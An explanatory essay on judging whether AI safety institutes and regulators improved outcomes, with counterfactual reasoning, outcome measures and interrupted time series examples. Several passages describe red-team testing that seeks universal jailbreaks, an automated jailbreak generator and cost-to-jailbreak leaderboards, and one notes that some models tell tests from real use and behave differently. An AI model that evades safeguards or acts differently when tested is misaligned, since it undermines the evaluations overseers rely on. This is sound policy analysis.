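# Evaluating whether a new AI regulator or safety institute improved outcomes

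## What does it mean to say that a new body improved outcomes?

Since late 2023, governments have set up public bodies to address the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Some are regulators, which can demand information from companies and fine them. Others are safety institutes, which test AI models and do research but usually cannot approve or ban models or fine companies. Ten such institutes and offices, from nine countries and the European Union, now meet in an international network, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Here, "new body" means a newly created regulator or safety institute whose effect someone wants to judge.

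Judging whether a new body improved outcomes requires impact evaluation, a set of methods that economists and epidemiologists developed on older policies. The term can be confusing because people who work on AI nearly always use "evaluation" to mean testing a model. The evaluations that a safety institute publishes describe how models behaved, and even many excellent ones would not show whether the institute improved outcomes.

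### The bodies and their powers

The UK moved first, and in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), ministers gave the new institute the jobs of testing advanced models, doing safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. The institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it not to work on bias or freedom of speech, as set out in the department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, under the reorganisation in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

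About 100 people work at the institute. According to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026, members of its red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) spent their days getting chatbots to bypass their safeguards, then told the companies what had worked. The institute publishes some of its research and keeps a lot of it private. It cannot make a company hand over a model, so its access before release depends on goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts how that goodwill failed for 17 days in autumn 2026.

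The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties as making voluntary agreements with developers, testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and helping write guidelines and voluntary standards. None of the listed duties lets it compel or fine anyone. It had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.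 By November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator in the full sense. It oversees companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and agents. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request technical documents, run its own tests, order corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

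Three American states have laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. New York created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) to apply its RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports on their models and report critical safety incidents. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A separate university centre will test models and help DIGIT review the frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and adds protection for whistleblowers. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and adds independent audits.

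### The body, the law and the single action

The question "Did the AI Office work?" can be about the creation of the office, the law it applies, or one particular action it took. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and the answers can differ.

The UK institute has almost no law behind it, so any effect it has must come from its staff, their tests and companies' willingness to listen. New York formed its office to apply the act, so the legal duties and the people who enforce them arrive together. Comparing 2026 with 2027 would measure their combined effect, and no amount of New York data alone could show how much came from each.

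The EU comes closer to separating the effect of a law from the effect of its enforcement. Providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine only a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Comparing outcomes before and after August 2026 might therefore help isolate the effect of enforcement, but every provider knew the date in advance. Some may have improved their compliance early because of the coming powers, and the comparison would then wrongly credit that improvement to the law alone.

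In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), the UK's AI minister, argued that laws to protect children in mills "achieved little" until the state created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He may well be right that the inspectorate had an effect and the earlier laws had almost none. But the act that created the inspectorate also set stricter limits on children's working hours, so the law and the body changed at the same time, which is the same problem as in the New York example.

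A single action is the narrowest thing to evaluate and usually the easiest. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One batch went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the office. The effect of that batch is the number of summaries that follow, minus the number the same companies would have published without a letter. A large effect would show that formal letters get companies to produce documents. It would not establish the AI Office's overall value, since a regulator also influences companies it never writes to, or show that the summaries make anyone safer.

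### The effect as a difference between two outcomes

Statisticians have a compact way to write down what all these questions have in common. Take an outcome Y for one unit in one period: say, the number of serious AI incidents in a certain country in 2027. Imagine two versions of that year, identical up to the moment when the government either creates the body or does not. Then

effect = Y(with body) − Y(without body)

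Y(with body) and Y(without body) are called potential outcomes, and only one of them ever happens. If the government creates the body, we see Y(with body), and Y(without body) is the counterfactual, meaning what the same outcome would have been without the body. We can't observe an effect directly because we never see both, so every figure for an effect relies on an estimate of the one we didn't see.

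The conclusion can depend heavily on that estimate. In a hypothetical example, a country has 100 serious incidents in 2026, opens a regulator on 1 January 2027, and has 140 serious incidents that year.

| Incidents in 2027 without the regulator | Incidents in 2027 as observed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | −60 |
| 140 | 140 | 0 |
| 120 | 140 | +20 |

A negative effect is good here because it means fewer incidents. If the use of AI was growing so fast that the country was heading for 200 incidents, the regulator prevented 60, even though the total rose by 40. If the country was heading for 120, the regulator caused 20 more. The observed figures, 100 and 140, are consistent with every row. The 100 isn't part of the calculation and matters only as evidence of what 2027 would have looked like without the regulator. Methods for estimating effects differ mostly in whether they take such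 evidence from the body's own past, from other places and firms, or from a mixture of these.

Real claims often report an improvement without showing how much of it the new body caused. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* quotes Narayan as saying in October 2026 that the government's central vulnerability-monitoring service had helped to cut the time taken to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight. To work out how much of that 42-day fall was due to the service, we need to know how long fixes would have taken without it. If better tools and more worried managers would have brought the time down to 20 days anyway, the service's effect is 12 days, which is still useful but much smaller than 42. Narayan's word "helped" allows for other causes. Some of the credit may belong to government hackathons in which staff used frontier models to find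 over 400 software flaws, which the government then patched.

An evaluation also has to specify what would have happened without the body, since something else would usually have filled part of the gap. The UK had a Frontier AI Taskforce before it had an institute. Private firms now test models too, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted their work. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked, in comments to the Associated Press, what role government testing plays if companies run or hire their own evaluators. If an outside firm would have found the same flaw a week later, the institute's contribution is finding it a week sooner. One reply is that some tests draw on secret national-security knowledge, and the British government argued in 2023 that only governments can run them. If so, no private firm would have found the worst flaws at all. Another reply is that a company can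 stop inviting a private tester. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes access today as a matter of company discretion, release by release and under non-disclosure agreements. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because the UK institute also depends on companies' consent.

Applying the formula also requires choosing units. The treated unit is the country, state, firm or product that the new body acts on, and a comparison unit is a similar one that it does not act on. For the UK institute, the treated unit is really the model or its developer, rather than the UK. Britain is home to no major AI developer, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and the models that the institute tests come mostly from American companies that sell them everywhere. If a company repairs a safeguard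 after a test in London, users in Italy get the repair too, so Italy is a poor comparison for the UK. New York's revenue threshold offers a more natural comparison, because a developer with $600 million in revenue falls under the act and one with $400 million does not, although the smaller firm may differ in other ways that matter.

These bodies also change over time, which complicates evaluation. The UK institute planned in 2023 to test for biased outputs, but in 2025 it had orders not to. The American centre has had three names and, if the Associated Press's sources are right, now reports informally to the White House. An estimate for "the institute, 2023 to 2026" averages over several rather different institutes, so a fair study has to specify which one it covers.

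### Doing the job, getting better, and getting better because of the body

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the UK institute "highly effective" because it found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, safety non-profits adopted its testing tools, it drew technical talent into government on lower pay, and ten other countries set up something similar. This is decent evidence that the institute did its job, but almost all of it concerns outputs, meaning what a body does or produces, and other people's regard for them. None of it shows whether anyone suffered less harm.

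Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. A fix is a change inside a firm, which is much closer to an improvement in safety than a count of tests is. But the company might have found the flaw without help, and perhaps nobody would have used it to hurt anyone.

Outcomes can also improve without the body's help. Customers may insist on stronger safeguards, or a frightening incident may persuade companies to spend more on security. And a body can help in ways that don't show up in its own statistics. A developer that expects the institute to red-team its model may harden the model beforehand, so the testers find fewer vulnerabilities. An evaluator who relied on that number would wrongly conclude that the institute was becoming less effective.

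Four problems commonly make it hard to estimate a new body's effect. First, other events may also explain a change. The EU's powers were only weeks old when President Trump asked leading AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact, so better safeguards that autumn would have had at least two possible causes. Second, the choice of cases can make a body look more effective than it is. This might happen if someone judged the AI Office by the 30-odd companies it wrote to because they were behind, since those companies had the most room to improve. Third, reporting can change. New York's count of incidents will probably rise once the law obliges large developers to report them, whether or not there is more harm. Fourth, some harms, such as the biological attacks that safety institutes test for, are so rare that a country would almost certainly record none in a given year with or without the body,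 so the estimated effect would be zero.

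## Which outcomes can be measured?

Estimating the effect of a new AI body starts with choosing an outcome to measure. The possible outcomes form a chain. The body's outputs, such as tests and fines, can lead to changes inside firms, such as a stronger safeguard (intermediate outcomes). These changes can then lead to benefits for people, such as fewer deaths or smaller losses (final outcomes).

A company can ignore a test result, or fix a flaw that no criminal would ever have used, so a large number of tests is weak evidence of less harm. Measures closer to final outcomes matter more, but they are harder to credit to the institute. For example, many things affect how much people lose to cyberattacks in a year, and an institute with about 100 staff is one of the smaller influences.

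### Candidate measures

The table rates some candidate measures on validity, ease of gaming and closeness to harm. A measure is valid if it tracks the thing it stands for. It is easy to game if the regulator, institute or firms can improve the number without improving anything else. It is close to harm if few other things have to go right before anyone is safer.

| Measure | Step | Suits | Validity | Ease of gaming | Closeness to harm |
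|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Output | Institute | Good as a record of activity, poor as a sign of safety | Easy: run more, shallower tests | Far |
| Information requests, orders and fines | Output | Regulator | Ambiguous: a low number can mean good compliance or idle staff | Easy: pursue trivial cases | Far |
| Published safety frameworks | Intermediate | Regulator | Weak: a firm can publish a plan and not follow it | Easy: make vague promises | Far |
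| Flaws fixed | Intermediate | Both | Fair, if someone weighs the flaws by severity | Moderate: split one flaw into several | Middling |
| Expert effort needed to defeat safeguards | Intermediate | Both | Good for the kinds of misuse that testers try | Hard, if testers keep their attacks secret | Fairly close |
| Serious incidents | Final | Both | Good only if reporting stays constant | Moderate: firms can label incidents as minor | Very close |
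| Deaths and financial losses | Final | Both | Best, but AI's share is hard to establish | Hard | The harm itself |

The number of models tested can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the institute's work. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. Anthropic did not share its Mythos model with the institute, the second time in a month that it had declined to submit a model, as Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The British government announced in October that its testers would keep their early access. A drop in that autumn's total would therefore have reflected a decision in Washington and lobbying from London.

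Counting published safety frameworks has a different weakness. Laws in California and New York require large developers to publish them, so the count will soon reach its maximum regardless of the frameworks' quality, and after that it can't show any improvement. A better measure would be the share of its framework's promises that a company kept, which the independent audits under the Illinois law might provide.

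The number of flaws fixed is a much better measure, but it depends on how hard people look. The AI Security Institute reported that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". OpenAI says that for this work it gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and switched off some protections so that they could examine individual parts. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but an institute with twice the access might find twice as many in an equally safe model. One serious flaw can also matter more than thirty small ones.

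For most AI risks, evaluators cannot yet measure harm directly. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) describes the findings of more than 100 experts, who concluded that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited for the vast majority of risks. Incident counts also change when reporting rules change. Evaluators will therefore have to rely heavily on intermediate outcomes.

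That reliance has a drawback, because the same experts warned that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk. The International AI Safety Report (2026) also notes that some models can tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently. Even a real improvement in one product may do little for the public. Suppose that 100 people would have misused a model and that a stronger safeguard stops 90 of them. If 70 of those 90 then succeed with a rival model, the safeguard has prevented 20 cases of misuse, rather than the 90 someone would count by looking only at the improved model.

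### What the UK publishes

The AI Security Institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in the year to March 2026. In its annual report and accounts, DSIT (2026) put the institute's work under "technology you can trust", one of the department's four priority outcomes. Emran Mian, the department's top official, reported that the institute had tested more than 30 leading models, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, reached agreements with the main developers on access to their models, and built up a technical staff of over 100. He also said that its free testing software, Inspect, had become an international reference point. The department also recorded a £240 million investment in the institute from a four-year research budget.

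The tests, the publication and the software are outputs, and the staff and the money are inputs. The access agreements come closest on the list to an intermediate outcome, since companies had to agree to them. But the agreements only let the institute do its job, which doesn't make a product safer until a test finds something and the company acts on it.

The figure for models tested is also less informative than it looks because it is a running total since 2023. The institute had already given the same "more than 30" in December 2025, so readers can't tell how many models it tested during the year, or whether that was more than the year before. The department listed the Trends Report as a "key achievement" under its heading for the institute. Publishing a good report on AI risks is a reasonable thing to be proud of, but it is an output rather than an outcome.

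DSIT tracks one indicator for "technology you can trust", the percentage of adults who say they have come across potentially harmful online content or behaviour in the previous four weeks. It comes from a survey by Ofcom, the communications regulator, and covers about 50 types of potential harm. The figure was 63% in spring 2022, 68% in 2023 and 2024, and 66% in summer 2025.

This indicator measures people's experiences, so it is much closer to harm than a count of tests, but the institute can do almost nothing to change it. Its staff test whether advanced models could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Even if they did this perfectly for a decade, about as many adults would see scams and abuse online. The latest survey also took place months before the Trends Report came out. DSIT acknowledges that part of the rise since the early surveys comes from new categories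 of content in the questionnaire, although reported exposure also rose within several of the existing categories.

The indicator makes more sense as a measure of online safety law, because Ofcom's codes on illegal content took effect in March 2025. DSIT wrote that it was updating its indicators to fit its new priorities. For now, the annual report has counts of the institute's activity and a national survey on a different subject, but no measure of whether AI companies' products became safer.

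### A fortyfold difference between two models

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how the institute tests safeguards, the protections meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Testers pose as attackers and look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. They then record how much expert time the search took.

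The institute compared the safeguards against biological misuse in two unnamed leading models released six months apart. On the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On the later one, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, which the institute rounded to 40. Safeguards still needed much improvement, since the testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tried.

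Expert time is a good intermediate outcome because it measures the product people use, rather than the intentions a company describes in a framework. It also reflects the time a real attacker would need, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. It can change before any disaster happens, which is important for harms that may never occur. A company would also struggle to fake it as long as outsiders choose the attacks.

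The 40-fold figure compares only two models in one of the best-defended areas, and it is sensitive to small differences in timing. If the first expert had taken 20 minutes, which is hardly a different result, the ratio would have been 21-fold. The institute's other comparisons were less favorable. Two recent models from different companies differed about tenfold in the time needed for the same category of request. One model's biological safeguards withstood attacks for five hours, but its safeguards against another kind of misuse failed in 10 minutes. The testers also cautioned that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answers were accurate or usable by a beginner.

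None of this establishes that the institute caused the difference, because nobody has estimated how long the later model would have held out if the institute had never existed. If the observed time was exactly seven hours and the company's own plans would have produced a model that held out for six, the institute added one hour. If the company would instead have left its safeguards at the 10-minute level, the institute added six hours and 50 minutes.

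Companies had their own reasons to improve their safeguards. According to the International AI Safety Report, several released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 after pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The institute's researchers also found that more capable models were not much better defended. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the strength of safeguards seemed to depend mostly on the effort and resources that went into them. Safeguards are therefore unlikely to have improved just because models became more capable, but this doesn't show why companies made the effort. The institute may have been part of the reason, along with customers, lawyers, competitors and the companies' own safety teams.

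The UK government has been less careful. Its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the difference between two models as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) goes further, stating that the institute's work with companies "strengthens safeguards in real systems". This causal claim may well be true, since companies do fix things that the testers find, but the factsheet offers no comparison with what the companies would have done anyway.

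### Newer figures from 2026

The AI Security Institute has not repeated the comparison in a second Trends Report. Its list of publications up to late October 2026 consists almost entirely of outputs, such as research papers, tools, partnerships and evaluations of individual models. In February it introduced one output that is directly relevant to the measure, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

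Expert time can fall over the years because attacks improve, even if safeguards stay the same. If a new tool cuts the search on an unchanged model from seven hours to one, the new figure is arguably the right measure of how safe the model is today, because criminals may get similar tools. But it doesn't show whether the company improved its safeguards. To find that out, testers would have to attack old and new models with the same tools and equally skilled people.

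Some newer evidence does measure every company the same way. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding one cost less than $300 for each of two models, while the other two withstood every attack, which put the estimated cost for them above $14,000. FAR.AI cautioned that it had tried only a selection of known attacks and that withstanding them does not prove a model is safe.

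The two models that held came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies with which the institute had done its biosecurity work the year before. This could be the institute's effect, or it could be selection, since a company that gives government testers deep access to its systems probably takes safeguards seriously already and would have spent heavily on them anyway. For the same reason, I would not put much weight on developers' own announcements. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, based on its own tests and a programme of internal and external attacks. This suggests that safeguards are still improving, but it offers little help in working out why.

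### Costs and side effects

Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that organisations often adopt AI systems without asking whether they work, for whom, at what cost and with what side effects. Evaluators should ask the same questions about the bodies that oversee AI. A regulator that banned every model would see very few incidents, so an evaluator who measures only harm will favour the strictest body.

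The best-known attempt to put a regulation's benefits and losses into one calculation concerns medicines. In 1962 the US Congress made companies prove that a new drug worked before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would approve it, to stop people from wasting money on drugs with exaggerated claims. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) asked what the public had lost in return.

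Peltzman used a simple model of the drug market before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an account by critics of the FDA, explains that in this model companies invested more in research when drug sales were high, and new drugs followed about two years later. The model matched the earlier years well and predicted about 41 genuinely new drugs a year after 1962. The actual average in Peltzman's data for 1963 to 1970 was 16, so he estimated that the law reduced the number of new drugs by about 25 a year.

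Peltzman found that most of the 25 drugs lost each year would have been effective. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a friendly magazine profile, he concluded that ineffective drugs were as common among new drugs after the law as before it. If 10% of new drugs were ineffective in both periods, the 41 new drugs expected each year without the law would have included about four ineffective ones and 37 effective ones. The 16 introduced each year with the law would have included one or two ineffective ones and about 14 effective ones. The law would therefore have kept two or three ineffective drugs a year from patients, along with more than 22 effective ones.

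Peltzman then valued both sides using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay for something and what they did pay. He concluded that the benefits lost on effective drugs greatly exceeded the waste avoided on ineffective ones, for a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. According to the magazine profile, the law also doubled the cost of developing a drug.

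One objection is that a counterfactual modeled on past sales would miss other causes of a slowdown, such as chemists having already found the easy drugs, and would attribute their effects to the law. Economists later used the British drug industry as a comparison to address this.

Another objection is to how Peltzman valued drugs. He used what buyers would pay, which is a good guide to a drug's benefit only if patients and doctors can tell whether it works, and Congress had passed the law because it doubted that they could. He partly addressed this by also using expert ratings of drugs. A contemporary reviewer in Reason predicted that the FDA's defenders would attack the premise that buyers can judge drugs, because they were unlikely to produce an equally good study showing net benefits. The reviewer meant this as a criticism of the defenders, but Peltzman's result does depend heavily on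 that premise.

Counts of new drugs also leave out any disasters the law prevented. The law followed the thalidomide tragedy, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects. According to the same review, Peltzman considered the benefit of preventing a "typical" disaster of this sort, but any typical figure is unreliable because there have been so few such disasters.

Newer work suggests that drug regulation does real harm, and that the amount varies a lot from case to case. *Peltzman Revisited* found that easier rules for generic drugs after 2017 were followed by more competition and lower prices, and that these gains outweighed a weaker incentive to invent new drugs. It also estimated that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Delaying a vaccine by a few months during a pandemic does far more harm than delaying a drug that resembles many others.

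An AI body's costs depend on its powers. In the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), staff wrote that they were not seeking to impose requirements on developers. The institute's costs are therefore mainly its budget, the time companies' engineers spend on its tests, and any delay companies choose to accept.

Stronger safeguards also sometimes refuse people with good reasons to ask. If biologists send a model a million legitimate questions a month, a new safeguard that raises the share wrongly refused from 0.1% to 1% blocks 9,000 more questions each month. An evaluator who credits an institute with the extra hours attackers need to get past the safeguards should also count its share of those refusals against it.

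A regulator that can fine companies or restrict their products might cause them to delay a release or skip a market. These effects are easier to study for AI than they were for drugs in 1962, because the same model often launches elsewhere on a known date. If a model reaches Americans on 1 March and Europeans on 1 June, the European release came 92 days later, although the company may have had other reasons to wait.

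## What can a before-and-after comparison show?

People usually judge a public body by comparing the years before it opened with the years after. That comparison assumes that without the body, the outcome would have stayed at its old level. This is hard to believe about AI, because more people use it every month.

In a hypothetical country, serious AI incidents rise by 2 a month, from 10 in January to 32 in December. A regulator opens the next January, and in its first year the monthly count rises by 1 a month, from 30 to 41. The average is 21 a month before the regulator opens and 35.5 after. The raw comparison therefore shows a rise of 14.5 a month, and a critic could truthfully say that incidents went up by more than two-thirds after the regulator opened.

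But incidents were already climbing. If they had kept rising by 2 a month, the second year would have run from 34 to 56, averaging 45. The regulator's first year had 9.5 fewer incidents a month than that, or 114 fewer over the year. With the same 24 numbers, the estimated effect is +14.5 incidents a month if the counterfactual is a flat line and −9.5 if it is a rising one.

### The interrupted time series model

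An interrupted time series is a before-and-after method that projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened. Evaluators usually estimate it with one regression equation:

Y_t = β0 + β1·t + β2·D_t + β3·(t − T0)·D_t + ε_t

Y_t is the outcome in month t, and T0 is the month the body starts, here month 13. D_t is 0 before T0 and 1 from T0 onwards.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
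|---|---|---|
| β0 | Level of the outcome at t = 0, just before the series starts | 8 |
| β1 | Change per month under the old trend | +2 |
| β2 | Immediate jump or drop when the body starts | −4 |
| β3 | Change in the monthly trend after the body starts | −1 |
| ε_t | Whatever the lines fail to explain in month t | 0, because the invented figures lie exactly on two lines |

The first two terms are the counterfactual, and the next two are the estimated effect, which is β2 + β3·(t − T0) in any month after the start. The estimated effect is −4 in the regulator's first month and −15 in its twelfth, with an average of −9.5 over the twelve months.

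The subtraction of T0 is easy to get wrong. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), a tutorial for epidemiologists, originally multiplied β3 by t instead of t − T0. Lopez Bernal and colleagues published a correction in 2020 because the older formula could lead people to misread the results. In the example above, the older formula fits the data equally well but gives β2 = +9. Someone who read that as the immediate change would report a jump of 9 incidents in a month when the count was 4 below trend.

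Evaluators also have to decide what kind of change to look for. Some policies are expected to work immediately (β2 only), some gradually (β3 only) and some both ways. If an evaluator of the hypothetical regulator allowed only for an immediate change, the regression would fit a single slope of 1.5 a month to both years and estimate the effect as −3.5 instead of −9.5. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the form in advance, from knowledge of how the policy works, because trying several forms and keeping the best fit makes evaluators more likely to mistake chance variation for an effect.

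Italy's smoking ban is close to the ideal case for a before-and-after comparison. The country banned smoking in public places on 10 January 2005, and researchers studied hospital admissions for acute coronary events such as heart attacks. Earlier research suggested that the immediate heart risk from smoke fades quickly once exposure stops, so they looked for an immediate drop. Using 36 months of data before the ban and 23 after, with 600 to 1,100 admissions each month, they estimated a fall of 11%. The study had a clear start date, an effect that should have been fast, and large counts, but an evaluation of a new AI body will rarely have all three.

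### Scatter, seasons and the number of months

Suppose the example's monthly counts scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of 5, about what chance alone would produce for counts of this size. The estimate of −9.5 then has a 95% margin of error of about 10.6 either way, so the data are compatible with anything from 20 fewer incidents a month to 1 more. Most of this uncertainty comes from the slope, because a small error in a trend estimated from 12 months becomes a large one when the evaluator projects it 12 months ahead. With three years of steady growth before the regulator opened, the margin would have been about 5.

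That calculation assumes that each month's scatter is independent of the last month's, which is often false. A new scam that pushes the count above trend in March may still be doing so in May. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and it means each new month adds less information than an independent one would. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5, twelve months are worth only four or five independent ones for estimating an average. An evaluator who ignores this will report margins of error that are too narrow and find effects that aren't there. Splitting the months into weeks doesn't help much, because neighbouring weeks resemble each other even more. The usual check is to plot what the model leaves unexplained and look for runs of months on the same side of the trend line. If there are runs, some regression methods allow for them.

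Seasonal patterns cause some of these runs and can also bias the result directly. If students account for many incidents and a regulator opens in September, comparing the six months before with the six months after will make the regulator look worse than it is. Evaluators can add a term for each calendar month or fit a smooth yearly wave. In the Italian study, adding the wave changed the estimate only from 10.6% to 11.5%.

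There is too little data on the hypothetical regulator to include a term for each calendar month in the model. With one year of data before the regulator began and one year after, the model could only compare each month with the same month a year earlier, and that difference combines a year of ordinary growth with the regulator's immediate effect. With two or three years of earlier data, the two could be estimated separately.

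A before-and-after comparison has no fixed minimum number of data points, according to Lopez Bernal and colleagues. The number needed depends on the size of the effect, how much the data vary, and how evenly the points are split before and after the start. More history isn't always better, because an old trend may have little to do with the current one. For example, incident counts from before chatbots became popular would be a poor guide to 2026. The EU AI Office has had the power to fine for only four months, which is too short to detect anything but a very large effect.

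### If the trend would have bent anyway

The margin of error covers scatter around the projected line, but not the possibility that the line is wrong. Growth in the use of a new technology often slows as it runs out of new users. The regulator in the example may have opened just as growth slowed.

| Growth without the regulator | Average count without it | Observed average | Effect per month |
|---|---|---|---|
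| 3 a month | 51.5 | 35.5 | −16 |
| 2 a month (the old trend) | 45 | 35.5 | −9.5 |
| 1 a month | 38.5 | 35.5 | −3 |
| 0.5 a month | 35.25 | 35.5 | +0.25 |
| None | 32 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

If growth would have fallen to half an incident a month without the regulator, the regulator had no effect. If growth would have stopped, the regulator's first year was worse than it would have been without the regulator. The 24 monthly figures fit every row of the table equally well.

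Evaluators can partly check the projection with a kind of placebo test, pretending that the body opened on an earlier date, when nothing happened. If a line fitted to months 1 to 6 predicts months 7 to 12 badly, nobody should trust a line fitted to months 1 to 12 to predict the next year. A good result shows that the trend used to be steady, but the trend could still have changed in the month the regulator opened, even without the regulator. This is more likely than it sounds, because governments often create regulators after an unusually bad spell, when the trend is steeper than it would have remained.

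Outside information about what caused the growth helps more. If incidents per user were stable before the regulator was introduced and the number of users afterwards is known, an evaluator can project incidents from the number of users instead of from the trend over time.

### Workplace deaths before and after OSHA

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety standards and inspects workplaces, began work in 1971. A raw before-and-after comparison makes it look effective. An anniversary article in the National Law Review reported that deaths at work fell from about 14,000 in 1970 to about 4,400 in 2012, even though the workforce nearly doubled. According to *Workplace Safety Policy* (Kniesner and Leeth, 2000), OSHA took credit for a 57% fall in the death rate.

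But the rate had been falling for decades. Kniesner and Leeth, two economists critical of OSHA, give 37 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1933, 18 in 1970 and 8 in 1993. To find OSHA's effect, an evaluator has to project the 1933–1970 trend to 1993. The evaluator could assume that the rate would have kept falling by the same number of deaths per 100,000 each year, or by the same percentage.

| Counterfactual | Expected rate in 1993 | Actual rate | Implied effect |
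|---|---|---|---|
| Rate stays at its 1970 level (the raw comparison) | 18 | 8 | −10 |
| Same yearly fall in points (0.51) | 6.2 | 8 | +1.8 |
| Same yearly fall in percent (1.9%) | 11.5 | 8 | −3.5 |

In a workforce of 100 million, the second row means 1,800 extra deaths in 1993 and the third means 3,500 fewer, though both rows use the same three numbers.

This largely explains why the same economists have described the trend in opposite ways. Kniesner and Leeth (1995), in *Abolishing OSHA*, compared the size of the drops. They found that the drop from 1947 to 1970 was 70% larger than the drop from 1970 to 1993, and suggested that OSHA "might actually have slowed" the decline. Kniesner was still arguing in 2002 that the decline did not accelerate after 1970, as EHS Today's *Economist* (2002) reported. Leeth (2012), in *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, instead used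 percentages and calculated a yearly decline of 2.2% before OSHA and 3.5% after. He divided the earlier fall over 33 years, but 1933 to 1970 is 37 years, so the earlier figure should be about 1.9%, which makes the acceleration larger.

Percentages are the better choice over a period this long. A straight line through the 1933 and 1970 figures reaches zero deaths in about 2005, but the actual rate that year was 4.0, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Workplace fatalities per 100,000 workers, 1970–2013*.

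This doesn't show that OSHA cut the death rate by 3.5 points. Employment was moving from mines and factories to offices and shops, states were changing their compensation schemes for injured workers, and safety technology was improving. CDC's *Improvements in Workplace Safety* (1999), a public-health review that is much more favorable to regulation, also credits better medical care for injured people. Any of these could have sped up the decline in the same decades.

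Estimates from inspections suggest that OSHA's effect was too small to detect in the national trend. Kniesner and Leeth started from a well-known study that found 22% fewer workdays lost to injury over three years at firms that OSHA had inspected and fined. Because OSHA inspects and fines so few firms, they put the effect on all injuries below 1%. Adding an estimate for firms that improved out of fear of inspection brought the total to 4.6% at most. If the same share applied to deaths, OSHA would have prevented about 0.4 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1993, while the two ways of extending the old trend differ by 5.3 deaths per 100,000. A regulator could therefore be well worth its budget and still have an effect too small to detect with this comparison.

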